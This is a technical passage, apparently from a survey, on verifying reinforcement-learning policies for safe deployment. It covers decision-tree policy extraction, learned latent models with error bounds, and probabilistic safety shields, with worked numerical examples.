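The test conditions raise the same problem as the starting points. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) notes that conclusions from simulation depend strongly on how well the sampled conditions cover those in operation. For example, if no test run includes a wet floor, adding more runs under the same conditions provides no evidence about how the policy performs on one.

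### Combining sampling with proof

Some recent methods use sampling where a full proof is too difficult. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes a check for learned certificates and policies that lack a proof. The check treats the certificate and policy as a black box, simulates trajectories and gives each trajectory a safety score. This gives a probabilistic guarantee for a region of states, which the overview contrasts with a proof by reachability analysis.

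A learned certificate can be useful even if it isn't correct everywhere. In the room example, if the certificate gives the unsafe patch a poor score, the engineer can exclude the patch from the permitted starting points and test the policy on the rest. If it gives the patch a good score, the test can still miss the patch.

The target-set method in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* is another combination, because it extends a statistical guarantee for a single step to unlimited time.

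An engineer can also divide the initial states between proof and sampling. For part of the pendulum's range, MOSAIC proved that no failure is possible within seven steps. Suppose such a proof covers 90% of the starts that occur in operation. The engineer then needs to sample only from the other 10%, over the same horizon. If 299 runs from those starts produce no failures, the failure probability there is at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, so the overall failure probability is at most $0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.001$. Sampling alone would have taken 2,995 runs to establish the same bound, and it would not have ruled out an unsafe region within the 90%.

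## Extracting a simpler policy and verifying it

An engineer who cannot verify a network can train a simpler policy to imitate it, verify the simpler policy, and deploy that policy instead of the network. Researchers call this policy extraction. The extracted policy is often a decision tree, which applies a series of tests to the state, such as whether an angle is above 0.1, until it reaches a leaf that gives an action.

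A tree is easier to verify than a network because it divides the state space into one box per leaf and takes the same action throughout each box. The cart policy in the earlier example, which pushes left when $x$ is positive and right otherwise, is a tree with one test and two leaves. A tree's tests give the exact boundaries between actions, which MOSAIC has to search for in a network.

Trees are hard to train directly by trial and error. On a cart-and-pole task with a maximum reward of 200, one direct method averaged 104.3 after 200,000 training runs, while a tree extracted from a network scored 200.

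### How VIPER builds a tree

The simplest way to imitate a network is to record its runs and train a tree on the recorded states and actions. But the tree makes small mistakes, which lead it to states that the network never visited and for which it has no training data. DAGGER, an imitation method from 2011, solves this by also collecting states from the student's own runs. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, extended it to an algorithm called VIPER, which works as follows:

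1. Run the network several times and record each state with the network's action.
2. Train a decision tree on the recorded data, giving more weight to states where a wrong action is costly.
3. Run the tree, and record the states it reaches with the action that the network would have chosen in each. Add them to the data.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep the tree that does best in validation.

The weight of a state $s$ is

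$$\tilde\ell(s) = V^*(s) - \min_a Q^*(s,a),$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the expected total reward if the network acts from $s$ onwards, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the same quantity if the first action is $a$ instead. Suppose a pole is nearly upright, and the network expects a reward of 100 after pushing left and 97 after pushing right. The weight is 3. If the pole is about to fall and a push to the right would lose everything, the weight is 100, so the training data contain that state about 33 times as often.

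When a network outputs only action probabilities, VIPER uses their logarithms as $Q^*$. A state where two actions have probabilities 0.99 and 0.01 gets a weight of 4.6, and one where they have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 gets 0.4. This assumes that the network is more confident in states where the choice of action matters more, which is only sometimes true.

Bastani and colleagues use a corridor to show why counting disagreements is a poor way to judge a student. The agent starts in the middle, with nine positions on each side. A door just before the left end leads to a reward of 30, and the right end gives 29.5. The teacher walks left and takes the door. A student that always walks left disagrees with the teacher only at the door, but it earns nothing. One that always walks right earns 29.5, even though it disagrees at every step but the last.

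The weighting also makes the trees smaller. For a perfect score on the Atari game *Pong*, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes (tests and leaves together), while DAGGER needed 7,967.

### Proofs for Pong and cart-pole

The most complete proof concerns a toy version of *Pong*, in which a ball bounces off three walls and a paddle has to keep it from leaving through the fourth side. The state consists of five numbers, which give the ball's position and velocity in two dimensions and the paddle's position. VIPER extracted a tree with 31 nodes, and both the tree and the network played perfectly in tests.

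Bastani and colleagues then tried to prove that the tree never loses. They encoded the game and the tree as linear constraints over 40 time steps, long enough for the ball to travel down and back up. If every ball that starts in the upper half of the screen returns there within 40 steps, the same argument applies again, so the tree never loses. An SMT solver found a run in which the ball does not return in time. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it.

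The network did not have this failure. The researchers could repair it either by adding a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in the affected region, or by making the paddle slightly longer, which changes the game instead of the policy. With either repair, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses, assuming that the ball starts in the upper half and has a minimum vertical speed.

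The other proofs are weaker, as the table shows.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Reward of tree | Reward of network | What the proof covers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 | Never loses, after a repair | Under 5 s |
| Cart and pole, moving right | 3 | 200 | 200 | Pole stays up for 10 steps | 1.5 s |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 | Action stays the same near 5 chosen states | Under 2.9 s per state |
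| Half-cheetah (a running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | Nothing | – |

The cart-and-pole tree has a single test. The proof replaces the equations of motion with a linear approximation, which is accurate while the pole is nearly upright. But the proof does not bound the approximation error, so it applies only to the linear system.

Bastani and colleagues also wanted to prove that a cart-and-pole policy is stable, meaning that it brings the system back to its balanced position and keeps it there. The network and the tree both earned the maximum reward, but neither was stable, because the reward only requires the pole to stay above a certain height. They therefore extracted another three-node tree from a classical controller and proved that it was stable, which took 3.9 seconds. The proof covers starts in which every variable is within 0.03 of its target, and it again applies to an approximation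 of the equations.

For Atari *Pong*, they had no equations for the game, so they could only check single decisions. At each of five random states, they computed how far the state can change before the tree chooses another action. Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds for the same check on a network at four of these states, and ran out of time after an hour on the fifth. (The network in this comparison was not the tree's teacher.)

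These systems are all deterministic, so the proofs don't give a failure probability between 0 and 1. To get one, an engineer could apply a method such as MOSAIC to the tree, or use a model checker if she can list the states.

### What VIPER's theorem bounds

Bastani and colleagues also prove a theorem about how well the student performs. If $R$ is the expected total reward over $T$ steps, then with high probability and after enough rounds of training,

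$$R(\text{teacher}) - R(\text{student}) \leq T\varepsilon_N + \tilde O(1).$$

Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the average weighted training error, and $\tilde O(1)$ stands for a term that grows at most logarithmically. The proof requires a convex training problem, and training decision trees is not convex. The theorem therefore covers Q-DAGGER, an idealised version of the algorithm, but not VIPER, which is a heuristic based on Q-DAGGER.

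Even if the theorem covered trees, it would not bound the failure probability, because expected reward has the same limitation as expected cost. In a task that gives one point per step until the pole falls, up to 200, a student that averages 198 might drop the pole immediately in one run out of a hundred, or drop it just before the end of every run.

### Why a proof about the tree does not cover the network

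It is tempting to use the tree as evidence about the network:

1. The verifier has proved that the tree is safe.
2. The tree imitates the network.
3. Therefore the network is safe.

The conclusion does not follow, because the tree imitates the network only approximately and a single different action can cause a failure. In toy *Pong*, the extracted tree had a failure that the network did not share, and the reverse can also happen. If the engineer deploys the tree, she needs only the first premise, and the quality of the imitation affects the reward but not the proof.

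If she wants to deploy the network anyway, she can bound the difference between their failure probabilities. Suppose that both policies are deterministic and start in the same state, and that the same random events happen to both, such as the same gusts and the same sticky pushes. Their runs are then identical until they first choose different actions. Let $\varepsilon$ be an upper bound on the probability, at each step of the tree's run, that the network would choose a different action in the state the tree has reached. By the union bound, the probability that the two runs separate within $k$ steps is at most $k\varepsilon$. If they do not separate, they either both fail or both survive. Therefore

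$$\big|P_k^{\text{network}} - P_k^{\text{tree}}\big| \leq k\varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $k = 200$, the difference is at most 0.2. A network that agrees with a perfectly safe tree 99.9% of the time could therefore fail in up to a fifth of its runs. To guarantee a difference of at most 0.01, the two policies must agree 99.995% of the time.

The bound is close to tight in the worst case. If each step independently has a 0.001 chance of a disagreement, and the network's action then always causes a failure, the network fails within 200 steps with probability 0.18. But usually many disagreements are harmless. VIPER gives little weight to states where the action hardly matters, so a tree can be as safe as its teacher and still have a large $\varepsilon$. DAGGER's bound on lost reward similarly multiplies the error by the number of steps and by the most reward that one wrong action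 can lose.

The engineer also has to establish $\varepsilon$. If she does so by simulation, the tree gives her no advantage. If she observes 299 runs of the tree in which the network would have chosen the same action at every step, she can conclude with 95% confidence that the runs separate with probability at most 0.01. But 299 runs of the network without a failure would directly give the same bound on its failure probability.

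Comparing the tree with the network is more useful when running the network would be dangerous. A verified tree can control the real system while the network only computes what it would have done. If the two agree throughout enough runs, the engineer has evidence about the network before it has acted.

### A learned model with a bound on its error

VIPER's closed-loop proofs require equations for the environment. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, removed this requirement by learning a small model of the environment together with the simpler policy. They use runs of the original network to train:

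- an encoder, which maps each real state to a code of 9 to 16 bits, so that there are between 512 and 65,536 codes;
- a latent MDP, which gives the probabilities of moving from one code to another;
- a latent policy, which chooses an action for each code.

The latent policy can run in the latent MDP, where a model checker can compute its failure probability. It can also run in the real environment, where the encoder turns each state into a code. Part of each code records whether the state is a failure, so failure is defined the same way in both.

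To compare the versions, the researchers use bisimulation. Two states are bisimilar if they have the same labels and rewards, and if every action leads from both of them to each group of bisimilar states with the same probability. Their failure probabilities are then equal. In practice this is too strict, because two states whose probabilities differ by 0.001 are not bisimilar. The bisimulation distance is more gradual:

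$$\tilde d(s_1,s_2) = \sup_f |f(s_1) - f(s_2)|,$$

where $f$ ranges over a large family of properties, including the discounted probability of reaching a failure. If this probability is 0.10 from one state and 0.13 from another, their distance is at least 0.03. Bisimilar states have distance 0.

Nobody can compute this distance directly for an unknown environment. Delgrange and colleagues bound it with the transition loss $L$, which measures how far the latent MDP's predictions for the next code are from the real probabilities. At each step it takes the largest difference between the two in the probability of any set of codes, and it averages this over the states that the latent policy visits. For example, if the real probabilities of two codes are 0.7 and 0.3 and the latent MDP predicts 0.6 and 0.4, the loss at that step is 0.1. The average difference between the real and the latent discounted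 failure probability is then at most

$$\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}.$$

This resembles the bound $k\varepsilon$, with $L$ as the error per step and $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ in place of the number of steps.

The engineer can estimate an upper bound on $L$ from the latent policy's runs in the real environment. She averages, over all steps, 1 minus the probability that the latent MDP gave to the code that came next. For an error of at most 0.01 with 99.5% confidence, the researchers' formula requires about 33,400 steps. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes independent samples, but successive steps of one run usually depend on each other.

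This estimate can be far too high when the environment is random. For example, if the next code depends on a fair coin and the latent MDP correctly gives each outcome probability 0.5, the true loss is 0 but the estimate is 0.5.

In the first experiments, on five standard control tasks, the latent policies eventually earned about as much reward as the original networks. The estimated loss was mostly between 0.2 and 0.6. Delgrange and colleagues write that these values bound the expected difference between the two models, but they leave out the factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 99 for $\gamma = 0.99$.

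Training was also difficult, because the encoder tended to ignore most of its codes. On the cart and pole, with ordinary sampling of the training data, it ended up using only two. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) avoided this with a training objective based on the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another. The new method was up to ten times faster. The table shows its results for $\gamma = 0.99$, with the loss multiplied by 99 in the last column.

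| Task | Codes | Failure value in the latent MDP | Estimated loss | Bound on the average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.032 | 0.40 | 40 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0 | 0.38 | 38 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.002 | 0.65 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.070 | 0.13 | 13 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.035 | 0.54 | 53 |

Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so none of these bounds limits the real failure probability. A bound of 0.01 would require a loss of about 0.0001.

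The failure values are also discounted, so a failure at step 200 counts as only 0.13 instead of 1. If all failures on CartPole happened at that step, a value of 0.032 would mean a failure probability of 0.24. The bound is also an average over the states the policy usually visits, so the latent MDP could be much less accurate in the rare states that precede a failure.

The models may still be better than their bounds suggest. Delgrange and colleagues compared the policies' average discounted reward in the real environment with the value computed in the latent MDP. Both can range from −50 to 50 when rewards are scaled as the theory requires, and they differed by 0.04 to 4.3. This is encouraging evidence about typical runs, but it doesn't bound the probability of rare failures.

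An engineer interested only in the failure probability would do better to test the latent policy. The 33,400 steps needed to estimate the loss are enough for 167 runs of 200 steps. If none failed, she could state with 99.5% confidence that the failure probability over 200 steps is below about 0.03. The latent MDP, however, lets her check many other properties without collecting new data.

### Grids and policies trained in a verifiable form

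In *Efficient LTL Model Checking of Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems using Policy Extraction*, Jin, Wang and Zhang (2022) replace the network with a table. They divide the state space into a grid of equal boxes and run the network on five random states from each box they need. If the network outputs the same action for at least four of the five, they assign that action to the whole box. Otherwise they sample again. For continuous actions, they use the average instead. They then compute which boxes can follow each box and run a non-probabilistic model checker to test requirements such as "the cars never collide".

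The running time hardly depends on the size of the network. On a task in which a car climbs a hill, verification took 2,567 seconds for a network with two layers of 16 neurons and 2,574 seconds for one with two layers of 200. The running time depends much more on how many boxes the system visits. Four cars driving in a line have seven state variables but visited only 9,721 boxes, and proving that they never collide took 154 seconds. For a cart with a rotating arm, which has four variables, the analysis reached its limit of a million boxes, so the proof covers only 24 steps.

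Researchers can also avoid the gap between teacher and student by training a verifiable policy from the start. *Learning on Abstract Domains* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) trains the network on a finite set of abstract states instead of exact ones, so a model checker can verify the trained system directly. *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-Wise Linear Decision Neural Networks* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2023) converts a network into an equivalent set of linear policies that are easy to verify, then trains them. In both cases the guarantee covers the trained policy itself, because no extraction follows.

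### How much performance a small tree loses

The most recent comparison is in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* by Ringer and Tokic (2026), who extracted trees with at most 1,024 leaves from networks for ten tasks. Six of the results appear below.

| Task | Average reward of tree | Average reward of network |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 488 | 500 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
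| LunarLander | 233 | 149 |
| LunarLander, continuous actions | 236 | 262 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,023 | 8,898 |
| Walker2d | 1,815 | 3,917 |

On most of the ten tasks, the tree did about as well as the network, and on LunarLander it did better. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, two simulated robots that have to run or walk, its reward was only about half the network's.

Even a small loss of reward can matter for safety. A CartPole run earns one point per step, up to 500, and ends early only if the policy fails. The network averaged 500, so none of its test runs failed, but the tree averaged 488, so at least 2.4% of its test runs did.

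Ringer and Tokic then made the trees smaller. Their method counts how often runs pass through each part of the tree and removes the least used parts, as long as the average reward stays high enough. This reduced the CartPole tree to six leaves without lowering its reward. The method is risky for a safety-critical system, because the branch that handles an emergency may be one of the least used. The researchers recognise that some rarely used nodes are crucial and check the reward after each cut, but the test runs may include no emergency. They prove nothing about safety, and an engineer who prunes a verified tree has to verify it again.

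A tree small enough for a solver to verify may still be too large for a person to understand. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that VIPER's trees can have too many nodes for people to follow their decisions by hand. Programmatic policies address this problem by using short programs that a person can read and edit. But Bastani and colleagues report that neural networks outperformed the programs learned in one early attempt, even on the cart and pole.

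None of these studies found a small tree that matches the network on HalfCheetah or Walker2d. The VIPER tree for half-cheetah earned 96% of its teacher's reward, but it had 9,757 nodes (4,879 leaves), and its teacher was weaker than the one in the 2026 comparison. Delgrange and colleagues also found that policies for simulated robots are very sensitive to noise and laborious to distil into a latent policy.

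*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible balance between size and performance. VIPER uses CART, a standard algorithm that chooses one test at a time without reconsidering earlier ones. According to *SPOT* (2025), such algorithms often find reasonably good trees but can do arbitrarily badly. Finding the best tree policy is much harder because changing the tree also changes which states the policy visits.

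## Shields that block unsafe actions

A shield checks each action a policy proposes and replaces it if it is too dangerous. The network still makes most of the decisions, whereas an extracted tree replaces it entirely. The engineer computes the shield from a model of the environment without analysing the network, so the network can be any size and can keep learning behind the shield.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) defines a shield as a function that takes the history of the run and the policy's present choice, and returns the choice that the system carries out. The history consists of the past states and actions and the probabilities with which the policy chose those actions. The policy's present choice may be a single action or a probability for each action.

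Let $\nu$ be the highest failure probability the engineer accepts, and let $T(\pi)$ be the policy that results from running $\pi$ behind the shield. Ideally, a shield has two properties:

- Safety: for every policy $\pi$, $T(\pi)$ fails with probability at most $\nu$.
- Permissiveness: if $\pi$ already meets the limit, the shield never changes its choices, so $T(\pi) = \pi$.

Safety and permissiveness are each easy to achieve alone. A shield that always imposes the safest action is safe if a safe policy exists, and a shield that never intervenes is permissive.

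### When failure must be impossible

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues brought shields to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). Their shield has both properties when the limit is zero. An engineer can compute such a shield for a finite MDP as follows:

1. Mark every failure state.
2. Mark every state in which each available action might lead to a marked state.
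3. Repeat step 2 until it marks no new states.

The shield allows an action only if all its possible next states are unmarked. Every unmarked state has at least one such action, so a run that starts in an unmarked state never fails. The shield is also permissive. Every policy has a positive probability of failing from a marked state, so any policy that takes a blocked action exceeds the failure probability limit of zero.

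The earlier car that decides every 0.1 seconds can use this kind of shield. At 20 m/s, the shield replaces cruising with braking once the wall is less than 42 m away. It makes a policy that would have cruised until 10 m from the wall safe, and it doesn't affect a policy that already brakes at 50 m.

The classical shield's weakness is that it does not account for how likely a failure is. It blocks an action with a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a marked state just as it blocks one that is certain to cause a crash. Heck and colleagues tested it on a small corridor with slippery cells and a pit, where it allowed only 2% of the choices made by an agent trained purely for reward. If a hardware fault can cause a failure whatever the agent does, the procedure marks every state and the shield blocks every action.

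### Comparing each action with the safest one

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues proposed a more tolerant shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (2020). Let $V(s)$ be the lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve from state $s$. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the failure probability if the agent takes action $a$ and then acts as safely as possible. In the notation of Heck and colleagues, the δ-shield allows $a$ if

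$$\delta \cdot Q(s,a) \leq V(s),$$

where $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\delta = 0.5$, an action may at most double the minimum risk. With $\delta = 1$, the shield allows only the safest actions, and with $\delta = 0$ it allows everything.

The δ-shield checks each action separately, so it can allow several actions whose combined risk exceeds the limit. Heck and colleagues show this with a small model, which we can picture as a robot crossing three sections of ground. In each of the first two, the robot can take a shortcut with a failure probability of 0.1 or a detour without risk. The last section has no detour and the same failure probability as a shortcut. The robot's total failure probability is 0.1 with no shortcuts, 0.19 with one and $1 - 0.9^3 = 0.271$ with two.

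If the limit is 0.2, the robot may take either shortcut but not both. At each shortcut, $Q = 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$ and $V = 0.1$. With $\delta = 0.5$, the shield allows both shortcuts, because $0.5 \times 0.19 = 0.095$. With $\delta = 0.6$, it blocks both, because $0.6 \times 0.19 = 0.114$. No value of $\delta$ makes it allow exactly one. (Heck and colleagues introduce the example with a limit of 0.1. Two shortcuts exceed that limit, but by the figures in their later calculation so does a single one. The example works as intended with 0.2, the limit in that calculation.)

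Comparing risks by their ratio causes other errors. Suppose the limit on the probability of failure is 0.1, and the agent can choose once between a risk-free action and one that fails with probability 0.05. Every policy meets the limit, but the δ-shield blocks the riskier action for any $\delta$ above 0, because $V$ is 0. If the safest action instead fails with probability 0.1, a δ-shield with $\delta = 0.5$ allows an action that fails with probability 0.2, which exceeds the limit.

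At least for deterministic policies, a shield with memory can solve the robot's problem by allowing the second shortcut only if the robot took the first detour. Ideally, enough memory would always give a shield that is both safe and permissive.

### Why no shield has both properties

Heck and colleagues prove that this is impossible for any limit strictly between 0 and 1. Their example has five states and a limit of 0.5. From the initial state, the agent moves left or right at random, with probability 0.5 each. On each side, it chooses between a safe action, which ends the run successfully, and a fatal action, which leads to the failure state.

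Consider three policies:

| Policy | Action on the left | Action on the right | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-only | Fatal | Safe | 0.5 |
| Right-only | Safe | Fatal | 0.5 |
| Both | Fatal | Fatal | 1 |

A safe shield must change the "both" policy's choice on at least one side. Suppose it does so on the left. The left-only policy produces the same history and proposes the same action there, so the shield receives the same inputs and changes that choice too. But the left-only policy meets the limit, so the shield is not permissive. If the shield changes the choice on the right, the same argument applies to the right-only policy. Therefore no shield is both safe and permissive.

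More memory would not help, because the missing information is about the other side, which the agent did not visit in this run. The failure probability depends on what the policy would do on every possible path, but a shield observes only one. The problem disappears when the limit on that probability is zero, because a single path that might fail then breaks the limit regardless of the others.

The same argument works for other limits if the first step's probabilities change. For a limit of 0.1, the first step can fail with probability 0.05, end safely with probability 0.85, and lead left or right with probability 0.05 each. The total failure probability is then 0.1 with one fatal action and 0.15 with two.

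### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

An engineer therefore has to give up part of one property. Heck and colleagues design two shields. Each keeps one property in full and makes a simple assumption about the paths not taken.

The optimistic shield assumes that the policy acts as safely as possible on all other paths. It keeps a running total of the extra risk that the policy has taken on the present path, called the incurred risk:

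$$\sum_{k} \Pr(h_k)\,\big(Q(s_k,d_k) - V(s_k)\big).$$

Here $s_k$ is the state at step $k$, $d_k$ is the policy's choice at that step, and $\Pr(h_k)$ is the probability of the path up to that point. $Q(s_k,d_k)$ is the average of $Q$ over the actions in $d_k$, weighted by their probabilities. The shield allows a choice if the total stays within the budget $\nu - V(s_0)$. Otherwise, it allows only the safest actions.

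For the robot with a limit of 0.2, the budget is $0.2 - 0.1 = 0.1$. Suppose its policy takes the first shortcut with probability 0.5. The incurred risk is

$$(0.5 \times 0.19 + 0.5 \times 0.1) - 0.1 = 0.045,$$

so the shield allows the choice.

We can continue the example to see how the shield fails. Suppose the policy always takes the second shortcut. A run that took the first shortcut reaches the second section with probability $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$, and the extra risk there is 0.09, so the total rises by 0.0405 to 0.0855. For a run that took the detour, it rises by 0.045 to 0.09. Both totals are within the budget, so the shield never intervenes. But the policy's failure probability is

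$$0.5 \times 0.271 + 0.5 \times 0.19 = 0.2305,$$

which exceeds the limit. Each run counts only the extra risk on its own path, and the sum over all paths is 0.1305. In the five-state example the result is worse. The fatal action on either side uses exactly the budget of 0.5, so the shield allows both and the policy always fails.

The pessimistic shield assumes that the policy acts as dangerously as possible on all other paths. It starts from the highest failure probability that any policy could have, 0.271 for the robot, and tracks how much the policy's safer choices lower it. It allows risky choices once the reduction reaches $0.271 - 0.2 = 0.071$. Taking the first shortcut with probability 0.5 gives a reduction of only $0.271 - 0.2305 = 0.0405$, so the shield imposes the detour. The detour gives a reduction of 0.081, which is enough for the shield to allow the second shortcut. The failure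 probability is then 0.19.

The pessimistic shield is safe but not permissive. For example, it interferes with a policy that takes the first shortcut half of the time and never takes the second, even though that policy fails with probability only 0.145. Heck and colleagues prove that the pessimistic shield blocks a choice only if some unsafe policy would have behaved the same way on the path so far. The optimistic shield is permissive, but it does not ensure safety. It guarantees only that the shielded behaviour on any single path is consistent with some safe policy.

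### Saturated shields

Between these extremes are safe shields that allow as much as possible. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if it cannot allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. In the five-state example, there is one for every number $p$ between 0 and 1. It lets the policy take the fatal action with probability up to $p$ on the left and up to $1-p$ on the right, so the failure probability is at most

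$$0.5p + 0.5(1-p) = 0.5.$$

With $p = 1$, the shield allows the left-only policy, and with $p = 0$ it allows the right-only policy. Neither is better in general, so the engineer has to decide which risks to allow.

A saturated shield always exists, but the general proof uses the axiom of choice and doesn't show how to construct one. Heck and colleagues use logged runs to approach one gradually. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions and go through the log, which lists the histories and the choices that the agent proposed. For each entry, they allow the choice and recompute the highest failure probability of any policy behind the new shield. If that probability exceeds the limit, they block the choice again. In the five-state example, the resulting shield allows the fatal action on whichever side, left or right, comes first in the log and blocks it on the other.

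An engineer without a log can build the shield during operation by adding each run's choices after the run ends. Updating the shield at every step, so that a new choice takes effect at once, is unsafe. In the five-state example, whichever way a run goes, the update would immediately permit the fatal action on that side, so the policy would fail every time even though each updated shield is safe by itself.

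### How much the shields allow

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on the corridor, a power management task and two drone delivery tasks, with up to 87,000 states. For each task, they used an agent trained only for reward ("greedy"), one trained to prefer safety, and one that acted at random. The table shows some of the results. Each shield's cell gives the failure probability and the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. The log-based shields used a million steps of the agent's behaviour, and the δ-shield is a variant that allows a fixed amount of extra risk instead of a ratio.

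| Task and agent | Limit | No shield | Classical | δ-shield | Built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, greedy | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0, 2% | 0, 2% | 0.100, 20% |
| Power management, greedy | 0.05 | 0.479 | 0, 77% | 0.479, 100% | 0.050, 85% |
| Smaller drone task, greedy | 0.2 | 0.240 | 0, 21% | 0.240, 100% | 0.200, 66% |
| Larger drone task, greedy | 0.2 | 0.912 | 0, 16% | 0.139, 92% | 0.200, 74% |
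| Smaller drone task, random | 0.2 | 0.962 | 0, 72% | 0.052, 84% | 0.000, 72% |

The δ-shield often behaved either like the classical shield or like no shield at all. It exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations of task, agent and limit. When it met the limit, it sometimes allowed more choices than the log-based shield, as in the last two rows, but the engineer could not have known in advance that it would meet the limit. The pessimistic shield allowed almost the same choices as the classical one. The optimistic shield let the greedy agent fail in 59% of runs on the larger drone task, where the limit was 20%.

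Shields built during operation were nearly as permissive as those built from a log. Even the slowest handled about 700 decisions per second in runs of 50 steps, though this fell to about 300 in runs of 200 steps.

A log-based shield can also block choices unnecessarily. The random agent in the power management task had a failure probability of 0.131, already within a limit of 0.2, but the shield still blocked 16% of its choices after a million steps because it allows a choice only after an identical history. A memoryless version, which considers only the current state, blocked none of this agent's choices. On the drone tasks, however, the memoryless version was often much stricter than the one with memory. None of these figures measure the effect of blocking on reward, which could range from a small loss to failure at the task.

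### Letting the agent divide the risk

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, have the agent announce how much risk it will take on each path. They add a number $q$ to the state, which is the failure probability still allowed from that point on. A run starts with $q$ equal to the limit. At each step, the agent chooses an action $a$ and also assigns an allowance $q(s')$ to every possible next state $s'$. The shield accepts only assignments that satisfy

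$$\sum_{s'} Tr(s,a,s')\, q(s') \leq q \qquad\text{and}\qquad q(s') \geq V(s').$$

The inequality on the left prevents the agent from allocating more risk on average than it has. The other ensures that it never enters a state with an allowance too small for even the safest policy. If the agent chooses among several actions at random, the sum also averages over those actions. In practice, the researchers replace $V$ with a slightly higher value from interval iteration, because ordinary value iteration can underestimate $V$.

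Suppose the robot has a limit of 0.2 and takes the first shortcut. The shortcut fails with probability 0.1, and a failure state needs an allowance of 1. The allowance $q'$ for the second section must therefore satisfy $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9q' \leq 0.2$, so it is at most 0.111. The second shortcut requires 0.19, so the shield blocks it. If the robot takes the first detour instead, it keeps the full 0.2 and can take the second shortcut.

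Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every memoryless policy in the enlarged model meets the limit. A memoryless policy there depends only on the state and the remaining allowance. The proof shows by induction that the probability of failing within $k$ steps from $(s,q)$ is at most $q$:

- With no steps left, the probability is 1 in a failure state, where $q$ is also 1, and 0 elsewhere.
- With $k+1$ steps left, the probability is the average of the $k$-step probabilities at the next states. Each of these is at most $q(s')$, and the average of the allowances is at most $q$.

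Since the bound holds for every $k$, it also holds over unlimited time. The allowance is a supermartingale certificate, so every policy in the enlarged model already has one, and nobody has to search for it.

The guarantee does not depend on what the network has learned, so it applies from the first training run, when the network's choices are still close to random. The researchers also prove that if the engineer knows $V$ exactly, the best policy in the enlarged model earns as much reward as the best policy that meets the limit in the original one. If she has only an upper bound on $V$, the difference in reward shrinks to zero as the bound approaches $V$, provided that some policy is strictly safer than the limit requires.

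### How this fits with the impossibility theorem

The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues is safe, and every safe policy of the original model has an equivalent in the enlarged one. This does not contradict the theorem of Heck and colleagues, which concerns shields that receive only the history and the present choice. The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also receives the agent's plan for the paths that this run will not take.

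In the five-state example, the agent must assign allowances to the left and right before chance decides between them. With a limit of 0.5, the two allowances can add up to at most 1. The left-only policy assigns 1 to the left and 0 to the right, and the right-only policy does the opposite. To take the fatal action on both sides, an agent would need an allowance of 1 for each, which the shield rejects. When a run arrives on the left, its allowance shows whether the agent has given up the risk on the right. In the theorem, a shield cannot distinguish the left-only policy from the "both" policy at this point.

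The theorem still applies to a network that proposes only actions, but someone would have to choose the allowances for it, and any fixed rule would interfere with some safe policy. For example, a rule that always assigns the full risk to the left blocks the right-only policy. For a fixed policy, the engineer could compute suitable allowances by model checking its failure probability from every state, but she would then know whether the policy meets the limit and would not need the shield. This approach is therefore most useful when she can train the agent in the enlarged model.

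### Training with a risk allowance

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues trained agents with PPO on six tasks, with limits between 0.001 and 0.05. Four of the tasks were grid worlds with 81 to 900 states. The largest was a version of *Pac-Man* with one ghost, in which the agent collects coins. They computed the shield for it from a model that left out the coins, which don't affect safety, but this model still had over 100,000 states.

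The shielded agents met the limit throughout training on every task. In all four grid worlds, their reward reached or nearly reached the maximum of 1. On most tasks they learned slightly more slowly than agents without a shield, but on two tasks with lava they learned much more slowly. In those two tasks the shortest route was too risky, so the shielded agent had to find a way across a bridge or around the lava.

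The researchers also tested PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, two common methods that train with an expected-cost constraint. Both appeared to learn the constraint, but neither optimised the reward on every task. When the researchers raised the limit to 0.5 and trained for longer, CPO succeeded on two tasks and PPO-Lagrangian on none. The shield has an advantage in this comparison because it uses the model's exact probabilities, while the other two methods have to learn about danger from experience.

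The limit applies to each run, so training can still include failures. One of the grid worlds had a limit of 0.05 and at least 250 training runs. An agent that failed with probability 0.05 in every run would fail 12 or 13 times on average over 250 runs. If each failure destroys a robot, the engineer needs a much lower limit or has to train in simulation.

### Tools

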